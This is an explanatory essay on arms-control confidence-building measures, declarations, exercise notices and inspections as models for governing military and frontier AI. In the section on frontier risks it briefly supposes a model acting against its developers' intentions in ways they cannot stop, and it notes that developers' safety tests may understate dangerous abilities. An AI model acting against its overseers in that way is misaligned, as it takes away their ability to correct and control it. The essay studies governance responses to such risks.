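# Confidence-building measures and verification in arms control as a model for AI governance

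## What confidence-building and verification are for

Confidence-building measures and verification are practices that rival states developed, mostly during the Cold War, to avoid a war that neither side wanted and to check whether the other side was keeping its agreements. They range from a hotline between two capitals to foreign inspectors counting missiles at a base. Researchers and officials now propose similar arrangements for artificial intelligence (AI). In *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney (2020) argued that the Cold War measures could be one model for managing the risks of military AI, but would probably fail unless states adapted them to current conditions. How well the model applies to AI depends on which problems the original measures addressed.

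### How states that want peace can still fight

No authority stands above states to enforce a bargain between them. The political scientist Robert Jervis examined the consequences in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), starting from Rousseau's story of the Stag Hunt. A group of hunters can trap a stag and eat well if all of them stay at their posts, but if one runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Every hunter would rather have stag, yet each will chase the rabbit if he doubts the rest. Voicing that doubt makes matters worse, because the others then expect him to leave. For states, staying at one's post means restraint in arms, and chasing the rabbit means arming.

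Some invented numbers show how much trust this takes. Suppose a state values mutual restraint at 4, arming while the other side holds back at 3, an arms race at 2, and being the only one unarmed at x. If p is the probability that the other side holds back, restraint is the better choice when 4p + x(1 − p) is greater than 3p + 2(1 − p). If x is 1, the state must believe the other side is more likely than not to hold back. If being caught unarmed means conquest, and x falls to −10, it must be more than 92 per cent sure, even though neither state has become greedier. Jervis held that this fear of exploitation drives the problem more than anything else, and that states able to survive a surprise attack can wait and see. For the same reason, some American analysts argued around 1960 that both countries would be safer if the Soviet Union protected its missiles against attack.

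States can rarely wait to see what others will do, because most of what makes one state safer makes another less safe. This is the security dilemma. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could raid any coast and cut off any colony. Jervis added that leaders often fail to notice how their own arms affect others. In 1949 the US Secretary of State, Dean Acheson, told the Senate that only a country planning aggression had cause to fear the NATO treaty. By that reasoning, a Soviet objection proved that the Soviet Union was planning aggression. A government that thinks this way and cannot see the other side's plans will prepare for the worst, and its preparations will then look aggressive to the other side.

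The best-documented case is from November 1983, when NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) published the 1990 review of it by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. Soviet leaders already feared a surprise attack and had ordered their intelligence services to look for signs of one. They also fed some 40,000 weighted military, political and economic factors into a computer model meant to help judge whether and when an attack would come. NATO's actions then resembled the signs they were looking for. It flew 19,000 US soldiers to Europe in 170 flights under radio silence as part of the wider manoeuvres, sent messages that moved imaginary forces up to general alert, and had aircraft taxi out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads. In response,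 Soviet forces grounded all flights except intelligence missions for a week and moved nuclear weapons by helicopter from storage to the units that would fire them.

Leonard Perroots, an American general in Europe, saw signs of the Soviet alert and chose not to raise the alert level of Western forces. The board called his decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed", because nobody had told him what such signs might mean. An official US estimate in 1984 found that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of war. The board, which had access to the intelligence files and drew on more than 75 interviews, rejected that finding. It blamed analysts for assuming that because Americans knew they would not start a war, the Kremlin knew it too. Acheson had made the same mistake 34 years earlier. Historians still argue over how close the two sides came to war. The evidence that Soviet commanders were afraid is much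 stronger than the evidence that they were about to fire, and the board wrote only that "at least some" forces appeared to be preparing to pre-empt or answer a strike.

An accident can produce the same result as a misread exercise. A drone that strays over a border because its navigation failed is a nuisance in quiet times, but in a crisis the neighbouring country has to decide quickly whether it was sent on purpose. Specialists use the term "inadvertent escalation" for an unintended war that grows out of such an accident or misreading.

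### Hotlines, caps and inspections

A confidence-building measure is a step, usually voluntary, that states take to reduce misunderstandings between them by sharing information or agreeing on conduct. *Military CBMs*, a page by the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA), gives the usual definition: planned procedures for preventing hostilities and escalation, easing tension and building trust between countries. For example, the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 let their leaders communicate directly in a crisis without requiring either side to give up weapons.

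An arms limit restricts what a state may possess or do. If a treaty allows each side 100 long-range missiles, a state with 120 must destroy 20, and a state with 80 knows it will face at most 100. The limit changes or freezes the balance of forces. It also gives each side much more reason to cheat than a hotline does.

Verification means collecting and judging evidence on whether a party keeps a specific commitment. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), distinguishes it from monitoring, which is only the gathering of evidence. If a state declares twelve missiles at a base and inspectors count twelve there, that count is monitoring. Judging whether the state is complying also requires considering satellite pictures, counts at other bases and the chance that a thirteenth missile is hidden somewhere.

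UNIDIR describes several ways verification helps. It can detect violations, ideally early enough for the other parties to respond. Even imperfect verification can deter violations, because a cheat can never be sure how long the secret will last. It also lets an honest state show that it is complying. But a state that wants to inspect a rival closely must usually accept equally close inspection itself, and verification will not deter a government that does not care about getting caught.

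Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, applied the distinction to the AI dialogue and incident channel that the US and Chinese leaders agreed on in September 2026. Neither would restrain innovation in either country or shift the balance of AI power between them, and neither includes verification or enforcement. She concluded that they are not arms control and are better assessed as confidence-building measures, which are non-binding steps that make rivals less opaque to each other and may lower the risk of escalation. An incident channel therefore hasn't failed if AI development continues as fast as before, though it shouldn't be credited with slowing development either.

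In practice the categories overlap. European states agreed on verifiable confidence-building measures in 1986, and on inspections to accompany their exchanges of military information in 1990, so an inspector may be checking a declaration rather than a cap. Governments also disagree about what confidence-building is for. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Puscas, 2024) records that in the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, a number of states insist that it must not replace a binding treaty, while others treat it as a goal in itself. Britain argued that a treaty could not do the job of such measures, and that states would need them even if they had one. Both camps have a point, but they are talking about different dangers, since a hotline does not stop anybody from building a weapon and a ban on the weapon does not help an officer interpret a radar track.

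All of these tools work best between states that are frightened of each other. Jervis thought that inspection eases the security dilemma when each side is ready to cooperate if it expects the other to, because inspection raises p in the arithmetic above. Breaking one large bargain into many small ones also helps, because each side can check at every step whether the other has kept its word, and loses little if it has not. Cooperation is harder when a state would rather arm alone than see both sides hold back, which game theorists call a Prisoner's Dilemma. In a single round, such a state learns from proof of its rival's restraint only that it can safely take advantage. Cooperation then needs repeated rounds, and detection quick enough that a cheater loses more than it gains. With a truly aggressive state, reassurance can be the wrong policy altogether. Jervis's example was Britain in the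 1930s, which treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances.

### From the hotline to the end of New START

The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963. In 1972 they agreed on rules to prevent incidents between their ships at sea and accepted their first limits on long-range nuclear missiles. The term "confidence-building measure" entered diplomacy with the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which 35 states agreed to exchange information about major military activities, give notice of them and admit observers, all voluntarily. The Stockholm Document of 1986 made such measures verifiable. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors could visit each other's missile sites, and the Vienna Document of 1990 added inspections and yearly exchanges of military data across Europe. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which followed in the 1990s,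 had more extensive verification than any earlier disarmament agreement. Advocates of arms control for AI are borrowing from a practice that has since weakened. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026, and nothing replaced it. Perry World House (2026), a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, doubts that a model built for two superpowers can be adapted to three, now that China is expanding its arsenal.

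### The AI terms

Developers create a modern AI model through a training run, which is one very long computation over a large body of data. The most capable general-purpose models at a given time are called frontier models. Training takes place on AI chips, specialised processors that companies install in large numbers in data centres. Engineers measure the amount of calculation, called compute, in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The run produces the model weights, a file of numbers that is the trained model. Anyone with the file and enough chips can use the model, and copying the file costs almost nothing. Inspectors can count the chips in a data centre, but weights are harder to track because a copy fits on a disk.

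### Two problems under one name

Proposals to borrow from arms control address two dangers, and they are not always careful to say which.

One concern is that military AI could start a war or widen one. Armed forces want AI for analysing intelligence, recommending targets, command and control, and steering uncrewed vehicles. Puscas (2022), in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, listed ways this can go wrong. An air defence system could fire at something that is no threat, or a combat drone's software could mistake civilian buses for military vehicles and report them to commanders as such. Other failures, such as a mistake in planning a supply route, need not alarm neighbouring states. Horowitz and colleagues pointed out that until a new technology has been used in combat, states cannot be sure how it changes the unwritten rules of warfare, and so cannot be sure how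 a rival will interpret its use. According to Perry World House, the consequences of military AI depend more on how armed forces work it into their training and routines than on the scenario public discussion tends to dwell on, an algorithm that launches nuclear weapons by itself. It added that governments find that scenario fairly easy to disavow, although they have not formally renounced it.

The other danger comes from frontier models themselves, regardless of who builds them or whether a military is involved. Someone might use one to attack computer networks or make a biological weapon, or a model might act against its developers' intentions in ways they cannot stop. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026), writing from Tsinghua University, says incidents involving such systems are already increasing. Some proposals therefore call for the United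 States and China to slow or limit development. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank that has urged the US government to discuss the pacing of frontier AI with China, argues that this requires mutual self-interest, not mutual trust.

The two dangers may need different tools because information affects them differently. In a military crisis, much of the danger is that one side will misread the other, and a message that clears up the misreading removes that part of the danger even if neither side gives up any systems. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026) considers military AI the most tractable subject for US-Chinese talks because both governments want to avoid unintended escalation. A dangerous frontier model, however, remains dangerous even when the rival understands it perfectly. A hotline could carry news of an accident, but preventing one requires training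 the model differently, guarding it better or not building it. If states want to bind each other to any of these measures, they need limits, which require verification.

Specialists also disagree on this point. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants the dialogue to aim at agreements that would constrain China's AI development somewhat and American capabilities modestly. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* objects that this treats risk-reduction talks as an arms control negotiation. It argues that even a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines, which the analyst Paul Triolo has suggested, is too much to hope for in the next phase. The objection is persuasive as a forecast of what the two governments will accept soon, but it does not show that the smaller steps would be enough to address the danger from frontier AI.

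The usefulness of confidence-building and verification depends heavily on how leaders rank the outcomes. President Trump has said of the contest with China that "whoever wins AI wins". If both governments believe that, each would rather race ahead alone than see both hold back. They are then in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where reassurance achieves little and fast detection matters a lot. If they come to think that an uncontrolled model would also be a disaster for the country that built it, they are closer to the Stag Hunt, and credible inspection might be most of what they still need in order to hold back.

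A single event could also involve both problems. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reported the experts' warning that AI might disrupt the networks through which a government commands its nuclear forces, or might start a military cyber operation. Washington or Beijing might then have only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked. A hotline would help if the government at the other end knew what its own system had done.

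## Published declarations: arms, budgets and AI policies

The easiest way for a government to become more transparent is to publish a declaration, which is its own statement of what it holds, spends or does. Other states may or may not be able to check it. The United Nations collects declarations on arms transfers and military budgets every year, and members of the Biological Weapons Convention exchange a third kind. Inspectors don't verify any of these declarations. Governments' policies on military AI and companies' safety reports on their models have the same weakness, so the record of the older declarations gives some idea of what to expect from them.

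### The UN arms register

The General Assembly created the Register of Conventional Arms in December 1991. Early that year, a coalition had fought the Gulf War against an Iraqi army equipped largely with imported weapons, and diplomats hoped a public record of such purchases would reveal a dangerous build-up early and encourage restraint. Each year a state reports how many weapons it exported and imported during the previous calendar year in seven categories: battle tanks, armoured combat vehicles, large-calibre artillery, combat aircraft, attack helicopters, warships, and missiles and their launchers. Armed drones fall under combat aircraft or attack helicopters. Since 2003 states have also been able to report small arms.

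Returns are due by 31 May. UNODA's *Note verbale UNROCA Reporting Cycle 2026* (2026) reminded governments that a state that traded nothing can file a "nil" return. This is useful because it distinguishes a state with nothing to declare from one that has not answered.

Each sale should appear twice, once in the exporter's report and once in the importer's. If country A reports 30 tanks exported to B, and B reports 20 imported from A, one entry is wrong or the two governments counted differently. Reports under the Arms Trade Treaty of 2013, a binding agreement with a similar annual return, show how easily governments can count differently. Stohl and Bramlett (2025), in *Ten Years of ATT Reporting*, looked at the 23 states that publicly reported imports of major weapons for 2024. Sixteen counted actual deliveries, three counted the imports they had authorised, two mixed the methods and two did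 not specify. Botswana gave the source of its imports as "various". Even matching entries prove only that two governments agree, since both can leave out a sale they want to hide.

Outsiders sometimes find transfers that the paired entries miss. Wezeman and Wezeman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) compared the US return for 2022 with other public records in *International transparency in arms procurement and military expenditure as confidence-building measures*. The United States had declared 44 combat aircraft delivered to seven countries, but at least 17 more had gone to Qatar, South Korea and India, so the return left out over a quarter of the total. Qatar received 12 of the omitted aircraft, and a matching import entry was unlikely because it had reported to the Register only three times ever.

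More than 110 states a year took part in the Register in the early 2000s. By SIPRI's count, only 41 did in 2021, the fewest ever, then 56 in 2022 and 70 in 2023. The latest figure, from *Status of Reporting* by Nijs (2026) of the Arms Trade Treaty secretariat, is 72 reports on transfers made in 2025. UNODA nevertheless estimates that the Register captures about 90 per cent of the volume of the world's arms trade, because a few countries export most of the weapons and they report fairly consistently. The estimate depends heavily on those few, and Russia, then the second-largest exporter, did not report for 2022. Neither did Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Egypt or Pakistan, all among the ten largest importers, so a Russian sale to any of them that year would be missing from both the seller's and the buyer's reports.

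The data also arrive late. Governments need not report a tank delivered in January 2025 until the end of May 2026, and many miss the deadline. SIPRI counted 56 reports in 2022 on transfers made in 2021, and by August 2026, according to Nijs, the number of reports on that year's transfers had reached 65. Such delays are long for an early warning about tanks and far too long for AI, where a leading model can be out of date within months.

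For AI, though, the most serious gap is that states have to report only arms transfers. They may add their total holdings and purchases from domestic manufacturers, but of the 70 states that reported in 2023, only 12 included holdings and four included domestic purchases. A country that makes its own tanks can therefore double its fleet without reporting the new tanks. The United States and China develop their leading AI systems at home, so a register of AI transfers would leave out most of what each wants to know about the other.

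### Military budgets

The spending report is older. The General Assembly set it up in 1980 as part of an effort to cut military budgets, and the subject is still on the Assembly's agenda under that heading. Governments choose among four forms, and the UN's *Objective information on military matters, including transparency of military expenditures* (2025) contains completed examples of each. The standardized form is a large table. Its rows cover personnel, operations and maintenance, procurement and construction, and research and development, most of them divided into finer lines such as ammunition or airfields. Its columns are the branches of the armed forces. The simplified form, which Bangladesh used, keeps only the four main rows and a few columns. Armenia sent a single figure, 549 billion drams. Andorra, which has no armed forces, sent a nil report.

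Readers can check a grid's total against its parts, which they cannot do with a single figure. Albania's return for 2024 puts total construction spending at 6.50 billion lek, but the lines beneath it add up to 6.09 billion. This is probably a clerical slip, and anyone who notices it can ask the Albanian government about it. Governments that use the detailed form can still leave out the detail. Australia entered all A$14.1 billion of its procurement under "other" and left the lines for aircraft, missiles and ships blank. The grid also has no line for AI or software, so a government could double its spending on military AI, fill in every box honestly and reveal nothing about the increase.

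By July 2025, 62 governments had reported. Of these, 23 used the standardized form, 23 used the simplified one, seven gave a single figure, eight filed a nil report and one used its own format. In 2023, 64 governments reported, and in 2024, 57 did. The record is 81, for spending in 2001. The 2025 list did not include the United States, China, Russia, the United Kingdom or India, which together account for well over half of the world's military spending and whose budgets worry other governments most.

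### Biological declarations

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and its members have instead exchanged annual declarations since 1987. The forms cover high-containment laboratories, biodefence programmes, vaccine plants, unusual outbreaks of disease and past weapons work. While participation in the Register has fallen, the number of these declarations has risen from 17 in 1987 to 105 in 2023 and a record 113 in 2024, according to the UN's *Report of the Secretary-General on the Work of the Organization 2025* (2025). Roughly three-fifths of the members submitted one in 2024.

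More complete declarations are not necessarily more accurate. The Soviet Union took part in the early rounds of declarations while running a secret biological weapons programme. Biology is also a closer parallel to AI than tanks are, because peaceful and military work can use the same buildings, staff and equipment. A rival who knows that a laboratory or data centre exists still knows little about the work done inside it.

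### Why governments do not report

SIPRI attributes the gaps mostly to administrative problems. The United States missed the Register's 2022 round because of staffing problems and filed two years' returns in 2023. Participation in both UN instruments rose in 2023 after UNODA made special efforts to encourage it. SIPRI has also written a guide to compiling a spending return from a country's published budget, and more than 40 officials attended a training workshop on it in April 2025. Small ministries may have no one assigned to UN reporting, which would fit the Arms Trade Treaty figures. Of the 41 members that had not filed their 2024 reports by October 2025, Stohl and Bramlett classed 26 as least developed countries, small island states or both.

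This cannot be the whole explanation. Saudi Arabia has never reported to either instrument, though it can afford the staff to do so. The United States has sent no spending report since the one for 2015. Secrecy is an unlikely reason, because it publishes its defence budget in great detail. It probably doesn't report because it faces no consequences for failing to do so.

A legal duty to report does not ensure prompt or public reporting. Nijs found that 70 of the 115 states that owed an Arms Trade Treaty report for 2025 had sent one by late August 2026. Only 41 per cent had done so on time, and states withheld 30 per cent of the reports from the public. Confidential exchange among neighbours has a better record. Under the Vienna Document, which does not require publication, 46 of the 57 members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) shared their budgets for 2022.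 The comparison is a little unfair, since OSCE members are on average richer and have worried about each other's armies for decades. But it suggests that Washington and Beijing might share information about AI with each other that neither would publish.

The UN instruments made annual reporting normal for governments. At least 175 states have reported to the Register at some point, and researchers have a public record to compare with other evidence. It is much harder to show that the instruments restrained any arms build-up, as their founders hoped they would. In 2023, about three-fifths of all states took part in none of the UN or OSCE exchanges.

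### What governments publish about military AI

There is no register for military AI. States have mainly issued statements of principle. The best known is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and nearly 60 states endorsed. They agreed, among other things, to review the legality of military AI, test it, train the people who use it and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. They also agreed to publish appropriate information about how they were doing this, but the declaration set no form, deadline or list of fields, so nobody can say which states have kept that promise. The United States has since suspended its work on the declaration, as Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026) reported.

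The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands started, produced a second series of statements. About 60 states endorsed the text of the 2024 summit in Seoul. At the next summit, in A Coruña in February 2026, 35 of the 85 states attending signed, and neither the United States nor China was among them. The organisers did not invite Russia after its invasion of Ukraine. Kenya will host a fourth summit in April 2027. These totals count states that approved some principles, so they are not comparable to the Register's participation figures, which count states that disclosed data.

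The UN process has wider support but has produced less. In resolution 79/239 of December 2024, the General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views on military AI other than autonomous weapons. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) notes that only 31 member states replied, compared with 73 in a similar exercise on autonomous weapons the same year, and takes this as a sign that governments have less developed positions on the broader subject. The states that replied put transparency and confidence-building measures among their priorities for further talks, and the Secretary-General encouraged states to consider regional measures of this kind, adapted to AI.

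A follow-up resolution, 80/58, passed in December 2025 by 167 votes to 5, with the United States, Russia, Burundi, Israel and North Korea voting against. It led to three days of informal talks in Geneva in June 2026. Participants discussed options ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting to voluntary exchanges of information, but reached no consensus, according to *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026). The United States did not attend. Russia attended, opposed any binding measure and said it could accept further dialogue if every decision required consensus and all the major powers took part. China supported a new UN process. Several governments wanted a working group on specific subjects, including confidence-building.

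An information exchange could start without the United States. Just Security argues that a process counts as universal if every state may join, whether or not all do. That test is fair for a negotiating forum but poor for a data exchange, because the value of the exchange depends on which states submit data, as the spending report shows.

Published weapon-review policies are closer to real declarations. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions obliges its parties to determine whether a new weapon would break international law, but not to publish the answer. Some governments publish their review procedures. The Pentagon's 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before the armed forces field them. A foreign government can learn from the directive which questions American officials are supposed to ask, but not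 whether they asked them about a particular drone or what they concluded.

### Safety reports from AI companies

Companies make the declarations about frontier models. When a leading developer releases a model, it usually publishes a report, often called a system card. The report describes how the developer tested the model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and what safeguards it added. At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including China's Zhipu AI, promised to publish the safety frameworks that guide this testing and these safeguards. A 2025 California law required the largest developers to publish a safety framework, as well as a report on each new frontier model.

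Unlike the tank numbers in an arms return, some of the results in these reports can be tested from abroad. Once a model is on sale, a foreign laboratory can buy access to it and repeat some of the tests. For example, if the company reported that its model refuses to help with a certain kind of cyberattack, the laboratory can try to make it help.

This advantage is limited to what the company makes available. Outsiders cannot test a model that the developer uses only internally, and they cannot repeat tests on a version without safeguards unless the company provides one. The company also chooses the tests and decides how hard to try to bring out a dangerous ability, so a reassuring score may reflect a lack of effort. Its statement is addressed to customers and regulators, so a thorough safety report from an American firm does not commit the US government to anything or oblige the Chinese government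 to reciprocate.

There is also no obvious forum for bringing the two kinds of declaration together. The UN set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue on AI governance in 2025, but Bruun and colleagues point out that both deal only with non-military uses. If an army runs the same frontier model that a company sells to the public, diplomats at the UN would discuss the two uses in separate forums.

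### A sample entry for an AI register

Suppose country A has 60 armed drones that can navigate without satellites and recognise military vehicles, and has sold 24 more to country B. In the existing Register, A would report 24 combat aircraft exported to B and could voluntarily add its own 60. An AI register would need more fields. The entries below are invented.

| Field | What A declares | What another state could check |
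|---|---|---|
| Number | 60 in service, 24 exported to B | B's import entry; satellite pictures of drones parked outdoors |
| Maker and cost | A named company, $300 million | Contract notices and company accounts |
| Task of the AI | Navigation and recognising vehicles | B can test its own 24; others may learn something from wreckage |
| Human role | An operator approves every strike | B can test its own 24; nobody outside can check A's 60 |
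| If the radio link fails | The drone flies home | Radar tracks, if a link fails within range |
| Legal review | Completed in March under a published policy | The policy, but not the review |
| Test results | Mistook a civilian vehicle for a military one in 2 per cent of trials | Nothing |
| Software changes | Two updates since the last entry | Nothing |

The fields describing the aircraft and the contract are the easiest to check, but those describing the software matter most for the risk of accidental war. A can change the software without moving any drones. It could truthfully declare in May that an operator approves every strike, then remove that requirement in June. B's copies offer some insight, but sellers often keep a different version from the one they sell.

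Some entries that nobody can fully check may still be believable, because A gains from being believed. If one of its drones loses contact and strays over a border, A wants the neighbour to see an accident. A neighbour who already knows that such drones turn for home when the link fails can compare that with the radar track and may hold fire. A false entry would put A's own forces at risk. The test results are less believable, because A has a strong incentive to make them look good. But disclosing what the drones do when the link fails would also tell A's enemies that they can send them home by jamming the signal.

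## Advance notice and observers: military exercises and training runs

Unlike arms and budget returns, which cover the previous year, notice of a military exercise covers the weeks ahead, so a neighbour can compare it with what it then sees by satellite and from its border posts. The comparison is useful because an army preparing to attack looks much like one on exercise. In both cases troops leave their barracks, draw fuel and ammunition and move towards a frontier. From 1975 European states built up a system of notices, observers and inspections to help distinguish the two. Proposals for advance notice of AI tests and training runs resemble this system.

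### From Helsinki to Vienna

Under the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a state was to give the other 34 participants at least 21 days' notice of any manoeuvre with more than 25,000 troops, including its purpose, area and approximate dates. The commitment was voluntary, and hosts could decide how many observers to invite, if any. It covered Soviet territory only within 250 kilometres of the European borders, according to the introduction to the U.S. Department of State's *Document of The Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures and Disarmament* (1986). A British minister told Parliament that NATO countries had notified seven exercises in the measure's first six months, including every one above the threshold (Hansard, 1976).

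The next round of talks opened in Stockholm in January 1984, two months after Able Archer. NATO proposed specific measures within a week, while the Soviet Union and its allies preferred general declarations, and the two sides argued about this for 18 months. They came close to a deal only in late summer 1986, when the Soviet Union indicated that it would accept inspections. It had never before given foreigners the right to inspect conventional forces deep inside its territory, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved*.

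The OSCE's *Document of the Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures and Disarmament* (1986) covered the whole of Europe as far as the Urals. It was politically binding, so governments promised to follow it but no court could enforce it. States had to give 42 days' notice of an exercise with at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks, and of amphibious or parachute landings with at least 3,000 troops. If an exercise involved at least 17,000 troops, or a landing at least 5,000, the host had to invite two observers from every other state, brief them daily and show them the main combat units. Each November, governments exchanged calendars of the coming year's exercises. They could not hold an exercise with more than 40,000 troops unless it was in the calendar, and had to announce any with more than 75,000 a year earlier still. For example, a state that wanted to hold an exercise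 with 80,000 troops in 1989 had to announce it by 15 November 1987.

A state that doubted another's compliance could demand an inspection. The host had to reply within 24 hours and admit up to four inspectors within 36. The inspectors then had 48 hours to inspect on the ground, from the air or both. The host could dispute the reasons for an inspection but could not delay it on those grounds. It could refuse only if it had already accepted three inspections that year, or one from the same country. Three inspections a year were very few for a country as large as the Soviet Union, so inspectors needed satellites or other intelligence to decide where to go. An ally could also use up the quota with friendly inspections, and the participants promised in a separate statement not to exploit their alliances this way.

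The Vienna Document of 1990 added a yearly exchange of data on military units and their weapons, with visits to check the data. States revised it several times up to 2011, and lowered the thresholds for giving notice of exercises and inviting observers. The OSCE Parliamentary Assembly's *Parliamentary measure aims to modernize sharing of military information* (2012) gives the current thresholds as 9,000 troops for notice and 13,000 for observers.

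| | Helsinki, 1975 | Stockholm, 1986 | Vienna, 2011 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 21 days | 42 days | 42 days |
| Exercises that need it | More than 25,000 troops | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | 9,000 troops or 250 tanks |
| Observers | If the host wishes | From 17,000 troops | From 13,000 troops or 300 tanks |
| Inspections a state must accept | None | Three a year | Three a year, plus up to 15 visits to declared units |

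These rules would have covered only part of what frightened Soviet commanders in 1983. The Stockholm Document required notice when at least 13,000 troops in large formations arrived from outside Europe, so it could have applied to the 19,000 American soldiers who flew in that autumn. Able Archer itself would have needed no notice, because its forces were largely imaginary and the thresholds count only real troops and tanks. Warships and aircraft also remain largely exempt unless they support a land exercise or a landing, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Vienna Document*.

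### Open Skies

Observers on the ground see what the host shows them, whereas the Treaty on Open Skies allowed its members to photograph one another's entire territory from unarmed aircraft. States signed the treaty in 1992, and it entered into force in 2002. The observing country gave at least 72 hours' notice of its arrival, and officials from the host country joined the flight. The cameras could make out objects about 30 centimetres across, enough to tell a tank from a lorry. Each member had to accept a quota of flights, which was 42 a year for the United States and the same for Russia and Belarus together.

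Members of the Open Skies Treaty had completed more than 1,500 observation flights over one another's territory by 2020, when the United States left. Russia left a year later. Both countries had satellites with better cameras, so the flights were more useful to members without satellites. All members could obtain the pictures and discuss them openly, which governments rarely do with satellite intelligence. Similar flights over data centres would show new buildings, power lines and cooling equipment, but not what the computers inside were calculating.

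### Ukraine in 2014 and 2022

Governments used the Vienna Document heavily in the first months of Russia's war against Ukraine. By October 2014, according to Wikipedia's *Vienna Document*, 27 states had taken part in 19 verification actions in Ukraine, and 11 states, including Ukraine, had taken part in five in Russia. Ukraine accepted far more than the required three inspections because it wanted foreign officers to see that it was not preparing an attack. But in March 2014, armed men at checkpoints turned an international team away from Crimea, which Russian forces were then seizing.

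Russia has used an exception that dates from the 1986 Stockholm Document. If commanders call an exercise without warning their own troops, the state need not notify others until the exercise begins, and need not invite observers unless it lasts more than 72 hours. The exception is sensible, because an army cannot test how fast its troops react to an alarm if they have known the date for six weeks. But outsiders cannot easily tell whether the troops were surprised. On 26 February 2014, the day before gunmen occupied Crimea's parliament, Russia began a snap exercise with about 150,000 troops, more than ten times the threshold for observers.

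A state can stay below the thresholds by splitting an exercise, because they apply to a single activity under a single operational command. It can run three exercises side by side, each with 8,000 troops and its own commander, and put 24,000 troops in the field without notifying anyone. For the Zapad exercise of 2017, Russia and Belarus declared 12,700 troops, 300 fewer than would have required observers. Western estimates were several times higher because they included drills that Russia counted separately. The two sides could therefore disagree about the total even if they agreed on how many soldiers were in each place.

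In early 2022 Russia moved troops into Belarus for joint exercises whose purpose was disputed. NATO expected the number of troops to reach 30,000. On 10 February the three Baltic states formally asked Belarus for details under the Vienna Document's procedure for unusual military activities. Ukraine asked Russia its own questions and received no answer. Two weeks later, troops from the exercises crossed into Ukraine and advanced on Kyiv.

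The procedure did not prevent the invasion, and it is hard to see how it could have, because a government that has decided to attack can call its preparations an exercise and lie about the numbers. But the questions did give Russia a chance to explain itself, which an innocent government could easily have done. Russia's silence was useful evidence for countries still unsure about the danger, although American intelligence had been warning them for months. Notices and observers are better suited to a case like 1983, when neither side wanted a war.

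States knew about the loopholes but found them hard to close. The 2011 version of the Vienna Document ended 11 years of deadlock over updates, according to the OSCE's *Vienna Document 2011*. The next year, the OSCE Parliamentary Assembly considered a resolution calling for lower thresholds. Governments agreed on a few additions in 2012 and 2013, including notice of some exercises below the threshold. Full revisions stopped after the war in Ukraine began in 2014. An AI agreement would probably need revising much more often.

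### Notice of military AI tests

In the most detailed attempt to apply the Vienna Document to AI, Miotto (2025), in *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, left out most of the measures described above. Miotto, who works at the OSCE, expects rivals to regard observers as too intrusive and to refuse inspections of software. Researchers also have no reliable way of testing whether a military AI system will behave as intended, so inspectors might learn little even if they got in. He recommends starting with three other chapters:

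- Under the chapter on defence planning, states would exchange information on their military AI budgets, research, purchases and doctrine, and question each other about it.
- The chapter on risk reduction would supply contact points for explaining accidents, such as an AI-guided drone straying over a border.
- The chapter on contacts already requires a state that deploys a new type of major weapon to demonstrate it to the others. It could do the same for a weapon that uses AI, for example by showing how an armoured vehicle plans its route, without revealing the software.

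Miotto concentrates on hardware because a neighbour that finds AI-guided drones patrolling its border will care more about why they are there than about how well the software works. This is true on an ordinary day, but during a crisis the neighbour also needs to know what the drones will do if they lose contact or mistake a patrol for an attack. A demonstration that the host has rehearsed is unlikely to reveal this.

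Romansky (2025), in *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures Around Artificial Intelligence*, draws four lessons for talks on military AI from the EU's AI Act, which does not cover purely military systems. The lessons are to turn broad principles into specific requirements, concentrate on risks, involve companies and researchers, and create an oversight body. She also argues that exchanges of information can build confidence without verification. The European record supports this only in part. An unverified notice can prevent a misunderstanding when the sender is honest, but in 2022 Russian troops invaded Ukraine from manoeuvres that Russia had described as an exercise.

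Her point about risk does help with the problem of thresholds. The AI Act sorts systems by use and applies stricter rules to more dangerous uses. The Vienna Document sorts exercises mainly by size, which would work badly for autonomous weapons because fifty operators could send a thousand armed drones towards a border without coming near the threshold of 9,000 troops. A rule for drones could instead require notice whenever a state tests armed autonomous vehicles within a set distance of another country's territory or forces, however few people take part.

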